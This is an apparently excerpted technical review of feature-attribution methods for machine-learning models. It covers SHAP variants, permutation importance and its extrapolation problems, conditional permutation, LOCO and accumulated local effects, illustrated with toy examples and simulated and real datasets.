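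To compare methods, they simulated users who change only the features with the highest positive SHAP values, in the suggested direction, until the decision reverses. They measured how far each user had to move in percentiles of each feature. They trained tree-based models on two credit datasets and one on wine quality, and explained up to 4,000 rejected cases from each. On all three datasets, CF-SHAP led to the smaller change more often than SHAP with any of three standard baselines. The advantage tended to grow with the number of features the user could change.

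It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the new baseline. CF-SHAP had a separate trend for every applicant. Standard SHAP has no trends, so Albini and colleagues gave it one fixed direction per feature, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome in the training data. A fairer test of the baseline alone would give both methods the same trends. The simulated users also follow the explanation mechanically, and real applicants may not.

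The trend is an average, so differences in opposite directions can cancel, as in a partial dependence plot. Suppose an applicant is 40 and half of the similar accepted applicants are 30 and the other half 52. Their average age is 41, so the trend is +1, although 41-year-olds may also be rejected.

*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) addresses a different weakness of counterfactual attributions. When a change in the decision depends on two features moving together, ordinary Shapley values split the joint effect equally between them. Aumann-SHAP divides the move from the case to its counterfactual into small steps and assigns credit at each step, so the shares can be unequal. The direction of the effect still depends on which counterfactual is chosen.

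Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, use only one reference case. They borrow the idea from estate agents, who value a house by comparing it with a similar one that sold recently. Let $x$ be the house and $x'$ the comparable one. For each subset $S$ of features, they compute the model's prediction for a house that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $x'$. The Shapley values then divide the difference between the predictions for $x$ and $x'$ among the features.

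The result shows the direction of an effect because the difference in each feature is known. In an example from King County, Washington, a house had 430 square feet less than its comparable, which accounted for a \$27,000 lower prediction. Its traffic noise was two levels lower, which accounted for a \$38,000 higher prediction. For a house of 1,360 square feet, standard SHAP attributed −\$97,000 to its size with marginal sampling and −\$316,000 with conditional sampling, but in neither case did it give a specific size for comparison.

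Dividing a pairwise value by the difference in the feature gives an effect per unit. In $3a - 2b$, a case with $a = 0$ and a reference with $a = 1$ gives $-3 / -1 = 3$, the correct slope for $a$. Xu and colleagues calculated these ratios for house size, building grade and traffic noise, and counted how often they had the expected sign, which for size is positive. For the standard methods, they calculated comparable ratios from the differences in SHAP values between pairs of houses. The pairwise methods gave the expected sign most often for all three features, and the rate generally rose as the two houses became more similar.

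This is evidence that the explanations agree with what people expect of house prices. If the model had learned that larger houses were cheaper in some area, a faithful attribution would have the unexpected sign and score lower. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, where they changed only the size of a house and compared the change in its prediction with the change in the value attributed to size. The pairwise values matched exactly, as they must when only one feature differs. The standard methods attributed part of the change to other features.

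When several features differ, the pairwise value can hide direction again. In the model $ab$, compare the case $(0.6, 1)$ with the reference $(0.2, -1)$. Raising $a$ from 0.2 to 0.6 changes the prediction by −0.4 if $b$ is −1 and by +0.4 if $b$ is 1. The Shapley value averages the two and gives $a$ exactly 0, although the slope at the case is +1. A reference with the same $b$ as the case, such as $(0.2, 1)$, gives 0.4, and dividing by the difference in $a$ gives the correct slope of 1. So it helps to choose a reference that matches the case on the features that interact with the one of interest, which a general measure of similarity may not do.

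The impossibility theorem assumes, among other things, that the baseline has values outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. If the reference is close enough for its value to lie inside, the theorem no longer rules out a correct answer, though the answer can still be wrong, as the case of $(0.2, -1)$ shows. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a close reference may not exist for unusual cases, or when the data have many features and few similar examples.

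## What happens when a method tests feature combinations that never occur?

If two features are linked, an attribution method that changes one but not the other can produce a case unlike any in the data. Hooker and Mentch describe a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status across patients would make the method evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) adds the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

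The model still returns a prediction for a retired child, even though its training data contained no similar cases. This is called extrapolation. The prediction depends mostly on the type of model and on chance details of its training, and the attribution method averages it with the predictions for realistic cases.

### Where the unrealistic cases come from

Permutation importance shuffles a feature's real values among the cases, which can pair them with unrealistic values of the other features. For example, if two features are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of about 0.9, their values differ by more than 0.5 in fewer than 3 in 1,000 cases. Shuffling either feature raises that to a quarter of cases. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) plots such a shuffle, and many of the new points lie far outside the region the training data cover.

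A partial dependence plot pairs each value of a feature with every combination of the other features in the dataset, which can produce cases that never occur. The problem is usually worst at the two ends of the curve, where extreme values are paired with mostly ordinary rows. An ICE curve starts from a single real case and moves outside the range of realistic cases as the feature moves away from its original value. Hooker and Mentch therefore draw each ICE line solid only where the feature's value is plausible given the rest of the case. This requires an estimate of which values are plausible, which they had because they had simulated the data.

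SHAP with marginal sampling combines some features of the case with the remaining features of a baseline case. The pairwise house comparisons in the previous section also use such mixtures, which could include a house with a cottage's floor area and a mansion's number of bathrooms.

When LIME deletes words from a text, it can leave sentences that nobody would write. For tables, the usual software draws each feature separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur. Hooker and Mentch exempt LIME from their criticism because it examines the model close to real cases. But an altered copy of a real case can be close to the original and still be unrealistic.

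### Two models that agree on every real case

Suppose that the features $a$ and $b$ are always equal. Both are 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half, and the outcome is $y = a$. Compare two models:

$$g = a \qquad\qquad f = a + 10(a-b)^2$$

| $a$ | $b$ | In the data? | $g$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 11 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 10 |

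Both models predict every real case perfectly, so no accuracy test on real data can tell them apart.

Shuffling $b$ leaves its value unchanged in half the cases and makes it differ from $a$ in the other half. The predictions of $g$ don't change, so $b$ has an importance of 0 for $g$. The predictions of $f$ are off by 10 in half the cases, so its mean squared error rises from 0 to $\tfrac12 \times 100 = 50$. For comparison, a constant guess of 0.5 would have an error of 0.25.

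The partial dependence plot of $f$ for $b$ is flat. Setting $b$ to 0 in both kinds of case gives predictions of 0 and 11, and setting it to 1 gives 10 and 1, so the average is 5.5 each time. A reader might correctly conclude that $b$ makes no difference on average, but the height of the line is unrealistic, since no real prediction exceeds 1.

Here are the results for all the methods. LIME uses a kernel width of 1 and treats "absent" as 0, and SHAP uses marginal sampling with the real cases as its baseline.

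| Method | $a$ under $g$ | $b$ under $g$ | $a$ under $f$ | $b$ under $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.5 | 0 | 50.5 | 50 |
| PDP slope | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ICE slope, case (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| ICE slope, case (1,1) | 1 | 0 | −9 | −10 |
| LIME at (1,1) | 1 | 0 | −3.6 | −4.6 |
| SHAP at (1,1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

LIME gives $a$ a negative weight under $f$, although in the data the prediction rises whenever $a$ does. A narrower kernel makes this worse because the two copies nearest to $(1,1)$ are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which never occur. As the kernel shrinks, the weights approach −9 and −10.

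SHAP gives the same answer for both models, but only because two large errors cancel. Revealing $b = 1$ first raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 5.5, while revealing it second lowers the prediction from 6 to 1, so the two changes average to 0. A slightly different model, $a + 10a(1-b)$, also matches every real case but predicts 11 at $(1,0)$ and 0 at $(0,1)$. Its errors don't cancel, and the SHAP values at $(1,1)$ are 3 for $a$ and −2.5 for $b$.

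The model $f$ is less contrived than it may look, because for features that are 0 or 1 it equals $11a + 10b - 20ab$, a linear regression with one interaction term. Its error on these data is no higher than that of $g$, so an algorithm that only minimises this error could produce $f$.

### A simulation with a known answer

Real features are rarely identical, and training algorithms have habits of their own, so the example doesn't show how large the problem is in practice. Hooker and Mentch measured it in a simulation where they knew the correct ranking. They generated ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and an outcome with a little random noise:

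$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}$$

All the features were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, which had a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. Since $x_1$ to $x_5$ have the same coefficient and the same spread, they should tie in importance, below $x_9$ and $x_{10}$. Hooker and Mentch trained a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units on datasets of 2,000 observations each. They ranked the features by permutation importance and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations (50 according to the text, but 10 according to the caption of the figure with the main result).

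With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly, including the five-way tie. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear model's ranking stayed the same. The forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger coefficient.

In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and tried correlations from 0 to 0.9 and sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. Larger samples eliminated the inflation when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. The correct rank for both features is 4, counting from the least important, because they tie with $x_8$ for third, fourth and fifth place. Under strong correlation, their average rank never fell below 5.

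Others had already noticed this pattern in random forests. Hooker and Mentch cite Strobl and colleagues, who reported in 2007 that permutation importance favoured features that were correlated with others or had many categories. In a large simulation study in 2010, Nicodemus and colleagues found that permutation importance overestimated the importance of correlated predictors. Hooker and Mentch's contribution was to explain this by extrapolation. In 2021 they and Siyu Zhou published a revised version titled *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*. This title is more precise than *Please Stop Permuting Features* because the problem is shuffling a feature without regard to the others.

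### Why forests inflate correlated features

A decision tree divides the space of possible inputs into rectangles called leaves. For each input, it predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf. The leaves cover the whole space and each contains at least one training case, so a leaf that covers a corner with no training cases must also include cases from elsewhere.

Hooker and Mentch demonstrate the consequence with an outcome that depends only on $x_1$. A second feature, $x_2$, has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Nearly all the data lie along the diagonal, where the two features are about equal, and the top-left and bottom-right corners are empty.

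A case where both features are 0.1 has an outcome of about 0.1. If a shuffle changes $x_2$ to 0.9, the case moves into the top-left corner, but the correct prediction is still 0.1. In some trees, the splits that bound this corner are on $x_1$, so the leaf extends down to real cases with $x_1$ near 0.1 and the tree predicts about 0.1. In other trees, those splits are on $x_2$, so the leaf extends across to real cases with $x_2$ near 0.9. Those cases also have $x_1$ near 0.9, so the tree predicts about 0.9.

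The forest averages its trees' predictions, so if a fifth of the trees were of the second kind, it would predict $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$. Shuffling the irrelevant feature $x_2$ would then change the prediction and increase the error, so $x_2$ would get a positive importance.

Trees split on the irrelevant feature $x_2$ because it is a good substitute for $x_1$. Random forests usually offer each split only a random subset of the features, and when $x_1$ isn't in the subset, a split on $x_2$ works almost as well. These splits do little harm on real cases, where the two features agree. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 forests on such data and drew contours of the average prediction. Near the data the contours were vertical, as they should be when only $x_1$ matters, but they became more diagonal in the corners without data.

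This explains why an irrelevant feature can seem important, but in the ten-feature simulation both correlated features had real effects and both moved up the ranking. Hooker and Mentch offer a second explanation for that case. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal, their sum behaves almost like one feature with a coefficient of 2, which is larger than any other coefficient in the simulation. The trees therefore split on $x_1$ or $x_2$ more often, so the forest follows their effect more closely than the effects of other features, which it flattens near the ends of their ranges.

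Neural networks, which have no leaves, failed in a different way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data where only $x_1$ mattered. The networks disagreed with each other much more in the empty corners than near the data. Shuffling a feature moves many cases into those corners, where erratic predictions increase the error and therefore the importance score. The ICE curves followed the true relationship fairly well where there was data but departed from it elsewhere.

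Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation with 50 datasets per setting and got a different result for the networks. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest's scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ were again inflated, but the network's scores stayed close to their values for independent features, as did the linear model's. Their network had a mean squared error of about 0.01 on new data, the variance of the noise, so it had practically learned the true linear function and would also be right in the empty corners. Together, the two results suggest that inflation in networks depends on the fit of the particular network, while in forests it follows from how trees make predictions.

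### Boston house prices

Borgonovo and colleagues also studied real data, the Boston Housing dataset, in an analysis posted in April 2026. The dataset has 506 entries with 13 features each, such as the local crime rate and property tax rate. The task is to predict home values in thousands of dollars, which average about 22.5 with a variance of 84.3. The researchers kept the three models that predicted best: a linear regression with pairwise interactions, a neural network and a random forest.

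The regression was the most accurate of the three, with an $R^2$ of 0.92 on test data. Ordinary permutation importance ranked ZN, the share of residential land zoned for large lots, as its most important feature, with a score of about 220. Guessing the average value for every home would give a mean squared error of 84.3, so shuffling ZN made the model's error more than two and a half times that of a constant guess.

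They then restricted the shuffle so that the new values of ZN fitted each home's other features, and ZN's importance fell to about 0.72. The crime rate's score fell from about 95 to 0.65. The two most important features were now TAX, the property tax rate, and RAD, an index of access to major roads. A different way of restricting the shuffle reduced ZN's score only to 54, so the size of the drop depends on the technique.

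A drop of this kind doesn't prove that the original score came from extrapolation, because a restricted shuffle moves a feature less and gives a lower score even when the model is perfect. In the ten-feature simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the importance of $x_1$ from the true function. It fell by a factor of five, from 0.167 to 0.033, when they introduced a correlation of 0.9 and sampled in a way that preserved it. For ZN the factor is about 300. There is also direct evidence of extrapolation, because free shuffling gave the regression's predictions a long tail of values far outside the normal range, and the restriction removed most of it.

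SHAP had the same problem with this regression. Home 63 in the dataset had an actual value of 8.8, in thousands of dollars, and a predicted value of 6.0. Its SHAP value for TAX was 448. The prediction was only about 16 below the average, so the SHAP values of the other features had to sum to about −464. Across the dataset, the SHAP values for RAD went as low as −400. Borgonovo and colleagues plotted the predictions used to calculate the SHAP value for TAX, and one of them was about −1,000, or minus one million dollars.

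The regression resembles the model $11a + 10b - 20ab$ from the earlier example. With 13 features there are 78 pairwise products, and many of them rise and fall together. Terms with large coefficients of opposite sign can cancel almost exactly for real homes, but stop cancelling when one feature changes without the others.

Restricting the shuffle changed the random forest's scores much less than those of the other models. The forest's most important features were the percentage of lower-status residents and the number of rooms. One reason for the smaller change is that each tree predicts an average of training outcomes, so a forest can't predict a value outside the range of those outcomes, however strange the input. This limits the size of its errors but doesn't make them rare, which is consistent with the earlier simulation, where the forest's errors were small but all favoured the correlated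 features.

The results for the neural network are harder to interpret. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the overall effect of extrapolation on it as low, and the same features ranked highest with and without restrictions. But they also report that RAD's unrestricted score was about four times its restricted one, and call the scores of RAD and TAX inflated. Restriction alone can produce a fourfold difference for a strongly correlated feature, so this gap is weak evidence of extrapolation. The network's reported accuracy figures are also inconsistent. An $R^2$ of 0.85 implies a typical error of about 3.6, but the paper gives 12, which would be worse than always predicting the average.

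Hooker and Mentch also give an example with real data, but it supports their case less directly. They trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features and compared permutation importance with a version that retrains the forest after shuffling a feature. Temperature ranked high on permutation importance but low when the forest was retrained. Extrapolation could explain this, but so could redundancy, because the dataset also records a "feels-like" temperature that a retrained forest can use instead.

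### When the problem is small

If the features are independent, shuffling one of them produces combinations that could occur, so the model doesn't have to extrapolate much. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for this kind of extrapolation. In its simulations, correlated features get inflated scores but independent ones don't. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) says partial dependence plots capture the average effect perfectly when the features are not correlated.

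Zero correlation between two features doesn't guarantee that shuffling one of them will produce realistic combinations. If $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1 and $z = x^2$, their correlation is exactly zero even though $x$ completely determines $z$, and a shuffle can create the impossible pair $x = 0$, $z = 1$. Even when features are independent, a method can test unrealistic values of a single feature. Many programs draw partial dependence plots at evenly spaced points, and for a feature like income, a few very rich people can stretch the range so far that most of those points fall where there is hardly any data.

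The problem is also small if the model extrapolates the way the true relationship does. For a linear model without interactions, neither the permutation importance formula given earlier nor the slope of the partial dependence plot depends on the correlation between features. So if the true relationship is linear and the coefficients are accurate, the attributions are accurate too, even at combinations that never occur.

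Both conditions matter. In the example with $a = b$, the linear model $11a - 10b$ fits every real case as well as $g$ does and gives $b$ an importance of 50. Hooker and Mentch's linear models avoided this because they were fitted to 2,000 observations with very little noise and a correlation below 1, which was enough to estimate each coefficient accurately. With real data, nobody knows the true relationship in regions without cases, so an analyst can rarely verify that a model extrapolates correctly.

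Bad extrapolation is easier to detect. Borgonovo and colleagues compare the distribution of predictions on the altered inputs with the distribution on the real ones, using only predictions the method has already calculated. Predicted house prices of −1,000 are obvious in a plot of the two distributions, but the forest's mistake in the earlier example would not be, because 0.26 is an ordinary prediction.

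### The case for testing unrealistic inputs

Some researchers defend marginal sampling because they aim to explain the model. The function $f$ contains $b$ and the function $g$ does not. Shuffling $b$ reveals this difference by giving $b$ a score of 50 for $f$ and 0 for $g$, and no method that stays within the real cases could reveal it. Borgonovo and colleagues cite Verdinelli and Wasserman's proof of the general point. The proof concerns a measure based on independent draws, which equals half the permutation importance when the model makes no errors and the loss is squared error. This measure is zero if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature. Conditional sampling loses this guarantee and can also understate the importance of correlated features.

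The difference between $f$ and $g$ can matter in practice, because a combination missing from the training data may still occur later. A sensor can fail, a clerk can enter the wrong code, or a hospital can begin admitting a different group of patients. Even the standard example of an impossible combination, a pregnant male patient, can occur when a transgender man is recorded as male. If $a$ and $b$ were readings from two thermometers in the same tank, a fault in one of them would leave the predictions of $g$ either unchanged or off by 1, while those of $f$ would be off by about 10.

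This defence works better for the question of whether a model uses a feature than for how much it uses it. If we replace the 10 in $f$ with any number $c$, the model still predicts every real case perfectly, but the importance of $b$ becomes $c^2/2$, which can be arbitrarily large. The ranking of $b$ against other features would then depend on a number that the data don't constrain. The score also counts mismatched cases as half of all cases, when a faulty thermometer might produce one in ten thousand. The engineer would learn more from the predictions at the particular combinations a fault could produce, such as $f(1,0) = 11$, than from the average.

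## Do methods that keep inputs realistic solve the problem?

To avoid unrealistic inputs, researchers have developed several methods that change a feature only to values that fit the rest of the case. These methods mostly reduce extrapolation, but many also change what the importance score measures.

### Replacing a value with one that fits

Conditional permutation, which Strobl and colleagues introduced for random forests in 2008, shuffles a feature only among similar cases. It finds the other features strongly correlated with that feature, divides the cases into bins by the values of those features, and shuffles within each bin. In the pregnancy example, it would shuffle pregnancy status separately among women and among men, so no man would be recorded as pregnant.

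In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Jingyu Zhu and Daniel Apley point out that if a feature is correlated with many others, this method's bins have to be wide to contain enough cases, and shuffling within a wide bin can still produce unrealistic combinations.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* avoids bins by shuffling only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. Suppose a regression on a person's other features predicts an income of \$40,000, but the person earns \$43,000, leaving a residual of \$3,000. The method shuffles these residuals across people, so this person might get a residual of −\$5,000 and a new income of \$35,000. But someone with a predicted income of \$2,000 could get the same residual and end up with an income of −\$3,000.

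Borgonovo and colleagues prevent this by transforming the features first:

1. Replace each value of each feature with the value at the same quantile of a standard normal distribution. The median becomes 0, and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96.
2. Fit a flexible regression that predicts the transformed feature from the other transformed features.
3. Shuffle the residuals across cases and add them to the predictions.
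4. Convert the results back to the original scale by matching quantiles again.

The last step uses the feature's own quantiles, so the new values never leave its observed range. If the transformed features jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution (a condition called a Gaussian copula), the altered cases provably have the same distribution as the real ones.

The condition fails in the earlier example, where $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1 and $z = x^2$. The regression in step 2 can't predict $x$ from $z$, because positive and negative values are equally likely for every $z$. The residual is therefore the entire transformed $x$, and shuffling it produces the same impossible pairs as an ordinary shuffle.

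Replacement values can also come from knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features. A knockoff is built so that swapping it with the original leaves the joint distribution of all the features unchanged. Statisticians designed knockoffs to select features while limiting the share of false discoveries. An analyst can also replace a feature with its knockoff and measure the rise in error. Borgonovo and colleagues build their knockoffs on the transformed scale and then convert them back.

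The residual method and knockoffs, both restricted shuffles, should in theory give the same score, but they disagreed widely about the zoning feature in the Boston data. Either at least one of them estimated the realistic values badly, or the assumptions they share do not hold for these data. An analyst who doesn't know the true distribution has no easy way to tell which.

### Leaving a feature out

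Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) is the retraining test that *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* calls "algorithm reliance", and it needs no replacement values. If $f_{-j}$ is the model trained without feature $j$, the score is the difference between its error and the original model's error on fresh cases:

$$LOCO_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(y, f_{-j}(x_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(y, f(x))\big]$$

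Every input is a real case, so neither model has to extrapolate to artificial combinations. The method requires training one extra model per feature, which is practical for a small regression but can take too much computation for a large model with hundreds of features. Chance differences between training runs also add noise to the score.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, give a short proof that LOCO and conditional permutation measure the same quantity under squared error. Let $\mu(x)$ be the best possible prediction from all the features. Then

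$$LOCO_j = \tfrac12 \times \text{conditional permutation importance} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}\big(\mu(x) \mid x_{-j}\big)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average variance left in the prediction once the other features are known. The factor of ½ is there because conditional permutation compares two independent draws of the feature, and the mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. The equality holds for the best possible predictor. The two scores can differ for a real model or under other losses.

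### Conditional importance measures what a feature adds

If the other features determine feature $j$, the formula gives it an importance of 0, however heavily the model relies on it, because feature $j$ has no variance left once the others are known.

In the earlier example, $a$ and $b$ were always equal and the model was $g = a$. Shuffling $a$ among cases with the same $b$ changes nothing, so $a$ has a conditional importance of 0. Retraining without $a$ gives a model that uses $b$ and predicts just as well. Feature $b$ also has a conditional importance of 0 because $g$ doesn't use it, so neither feature has any conditional importance even though the model predicts perfectly from $a$.

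Two features can both score 0 even when they aren't copies of each other. Du and colleagues use an example where one feature is symmetric around 0 and another is its square. If the outcome depends only on the square, both features score 0 because neither adds anything once the other is known.

These zeros are the right answer for some decisions. A hospital that already has the result of one blood test can skip a second test that always gives the same result. But two zeros don't mean it can skip both tests, because each score assumes the other result is still available.

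The ten-feature simulation from the previous section shows the effect with correlated features that are not identical. Borgonovo and colleagues used the true function to calculate each feature's conditional permutation importance:

| Feature | Coefficient | $x_1$ and $x_2$ independent | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$ | 1 | 0.1667 | 0.0332 |
| $x_3$, $x_4$, $x_5$ | 1 | 0.1667 | 0.1756 |
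| $x_6$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.0417 | 0.0438 |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.1067 | 0.1124 |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.2400 | 0.2528 |
| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.3750 | 0.3950 |

Although the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay the same, the fivefold drop puts them below $x_7$, which has half their coefficient.

The last column seems to contain a small error. Features $x_3$ to $x_{10}$ are independent of everything else, so their importance can't depend on the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$, yet every nonzero value rises by about 5%. That rise is far too small to explain the drop.

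The new scores came close to these values for the linear model and the neural network, and were more variable for the random forest. This is good evidence that the techniques can measure conditional importance, but the simulation was a favourable test because it linked $x_1$ and $x_2$ with a Gaussian copula, as the theory assumes.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou knew about this effect when they recommended conditional scores in 2021. Zhu and Apley consider understating a feature's importance as serious a problem as extrapolation, partly because a correlation in the training data may not last.

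### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which Apley and Zhu introduced in 2020, are an alternative to partial dependence plots. They change a feature only by a small amount from its real value. To draw one for feature $j$:

1. Split the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
2. For every case in an interval, run the model twice, with the feature set to the upper edge and then the lower edge of the interval. Leave the other features alone and subtract the second prediction from the first.
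3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Shift the curve up or down so that its average over the data is zero.

As a formula, with $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ as the edges of interval $k$ and $n_k$ as the number of cases in it,

$$ALE_j(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{interval } k} \big[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\big] - c$$

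Here $k(v)$ is the interval that contains $v$, and $c$ is the constant that centres the curve.

In a continuous version of the earlier example, $a = b$, both are uniform between 0 and 1, and the model is $f = a + 10(a-b)^2$. With ten equal intervals, a case at 0.43 lies between 0.4 and 0.5. Setting $a$ to those two values gives predictions of 0.409 and 0.549, a difference of 0.14. For a case at 0.47, the difference is 0.06. The average is 0.1, and the ten intervals together give a rise of 1, so the curve for $a$ has a slope of 1. The curve for $b$ is flat. Both curves are correct for the real cases, because the method never moves $a$ and $b$ more than 0.1 apart and the small errors this causes cancel within each interval.

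Using differences also answers Friedman's objection to conditional averaging, because it keeps the effects of correlated features out of the curve. Both predictions in a pair use the same $b$, so any separate contribution from $b$ cancels.

Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia (2026), in *TWICE*, used ALE and partial dependence plots to examine a gradient-boosted model of Portuguese wages. Larger firms usually pay more, but in their results this premium vanished once the model accounted for other worker and firm characteristics. They interpret this as a sign that larger firms employ more skilled workers and have other features associated with high pay. Averaging predictions by firm size would have mixed these influences.

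Choosing the interval width involves a trade-off, because wide intervals move cases further from their real values and narrow ones contain few cases, which makes the averages noisier. For a feature that is only 0 or 1, the only possible interval is the whole range. In the original version of the example, where $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, ALE therefore has to run the model on the two impossible combinations. The differences for $a$ are 11 and −9, and they average to 1 only because the errors cancel.

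Even a small step can be unrealistic. The model $11a - 10b$ matches $g = a$ on every real case, but its ALE slopes are 11 for $a$ and −10 for $b$. Narrower intervals don't help, because any change to $a$ alone moves the input off the line $a = b$, where the data lie. ALE limits how far a model has to extrapolate, but the result still depends on the model's slope in a direction where there may be no data.

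### Importance scores from ALE

The variance of an ALE curve over the data can serve as an importance score. For a linear model, this score equals the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, regardless of how the features are correlated. But an ALE curve, like a partial dependence plot, can be flat because opposite effects cancel.

Zhu and Apley therefore propose "path ALE", which keeps the differences within each interval separate. It links one difference from each interval into a path and adds them up along it to make a curve. The feature's importance is the variance across all these curves. If the feature doesn't interact with any other, the curves coincide and the score equals the variance of the ordinary ALE curve. The recommended version links cases with similar values of the features that interact most with the one being studied. A simpler version links the smallest difference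 in each interval, then the second smallest, and so on, but this can turn noise in the model into apparent importance.

One test used neural networks trained on 100 simulated datasets of 200 cases each. Two features were almost equal and had almost the same true importance. Permutation importance, marginal SHAP and path ALE all gave roughly the right ranking on average, but they differed in reliability. On each method's worst dataset, the two features scored 0.689 and 0.005 with marginal SHAP, 0.201 and 0.930 with permutation importance, and 0.202 and 0.379 with path ALE.

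The other simulation had 10,000 cases and four features. By construction, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were equally important, and $x_3$ was less important but strongly correlated with $x_2$. The researchers trained a neural network, a boosted tree model and a random forest, all with similar accuracy. The recommended version of path ALE gave approximately the right pattern for all three models, but permutation importance and SHAP both ranked $x_3$ above $x_2$ for the forest.

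Path ALE can also reveal interactions. In a neural network trained on bicycle rentals, the working-day feature scored only 0.09 from the ordinary ALE curve but 0.56 from path ALE, the second highest of ten features. The scores differed because the feature interacted with the hour of the day. The network predicted rush-hour peaks on working days but not on other days.

On a laptop, the recommended version took about 2 to 3 seconds per feature, permutation importance 10 seconds to a minute, and SHAP 12 to 40 minutes. Permutation importance used 50 shuffles. With five, the default in common software, it would take a tenth as long, and most of the gap between it and the recommended version would disappear.

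These tests support path ALE over marginal methods when features are correlated, but they don't show that path ALE is better than conditional methods. Zhu and Apley left conditional scores out of the tests because they had already judged them unsuitable. They also defined true importance by the variance of the terms that contain the feature, and by that standard a conditional score is wrong whenever the features are correlated.

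Borgonovo and colleagues applied the opposite standard, conditional importance, to two ALE-based indices of their own, and neither matched the conditional values in the table above. One index, which averages squared slopes, gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ the same importance as $x_3$ to $x_5$, as if the features were independent. That is a failure if the goal is conditional importance, but it is the result Zhu and Apley would want.

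The second index has a more basic problem. It averages half the squared difference in prediction across each interval. For a linear model with coefficient $\beta$ and $K$ equal intervals between 0 and 1, every difference is $\beta/K$, so the index is $\beta^2/(2K^2)$. Going from 10 intervals to 100 would divide it by 100 without any change in the model. Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge that the indices are sensitive to the grid and conclude that the second is still affected by extrapolation. But the formula shows it would fail to match the conditional values even for a linear model that extrapolates perfectly.

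### True to the model or true to the data?

The same disagreement arises over SHAP. Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee's 2020 paper *True to the Model or True to the Data?* names the two positions. Marginal SHAP is true to the model because it credits a feature only if the model uses it, while conditional SHAP is true to the data because it runs the model only on realistic inputs.

In the example where $a$ always equals $b$, these are the SHAP values at $(1,1)$ for three models that agree on every real case:

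| Model | Marginal, $a$ | Marginal, $b$ | Conditional, $a$ | Conditional, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $11a - 10b$ | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first two rows show the best argument for marginal SHAP. A lender who must show that a model doesn't use a prohibited feature needs a method that can tell $a$ from $b$. Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Janzing and colleagues raised this objection in 2020, and Zhu and Apley show that it also applies when features are imperfectly correlated. If the prediction is $x_1$ and a feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, the average squared conditional SHAP values are 0.39 for $x_1$ and 0.20 for $x_2$.

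The last row gives the best argument for conditional SHAP. Real predictions are always 0 or 1, but marginal SHAP explains one of them with contributions of 5.5 and −5. Another training run could completely change these contributions without changing any real prediction. A biologist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease has little reason to care which of two equivalent genes the algorithm happened to select.

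So the choice depends partly on the purpose, but each option also has a practical drawback. Marginal SHAP is only as reliable as the model's extrapolation. Conditional SHAP requires estimating the distribution of the missing features given each subset of known ones, and poor estimates would bring back unrealistic inputs.

### Sharing credit among correlated features

Conditional SHAP gives $a$ and $b$ 0.25 each, while conditional permutation gives both 0. They differ because Shapley values also count the orders in which a feature comes first, when it isn't yet redundant. Some researchers want credit to be shared this way, and other methods can also do it.

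The simplest method is to treat correlated features as a group. If an analyst shuffles $a$ and $b$ together, so that each case gets both values from the same other case, every combination of the two remains realistic. All three models in the table then have a group importance of 0.5. The score no longer shows which member of the group the model uses, but when the features are identical, no one can tell that from the real cases anyway. Grouping works less well when the groups are correlated with each other, because shuffling one group can still create unrealistic combinations with the others.

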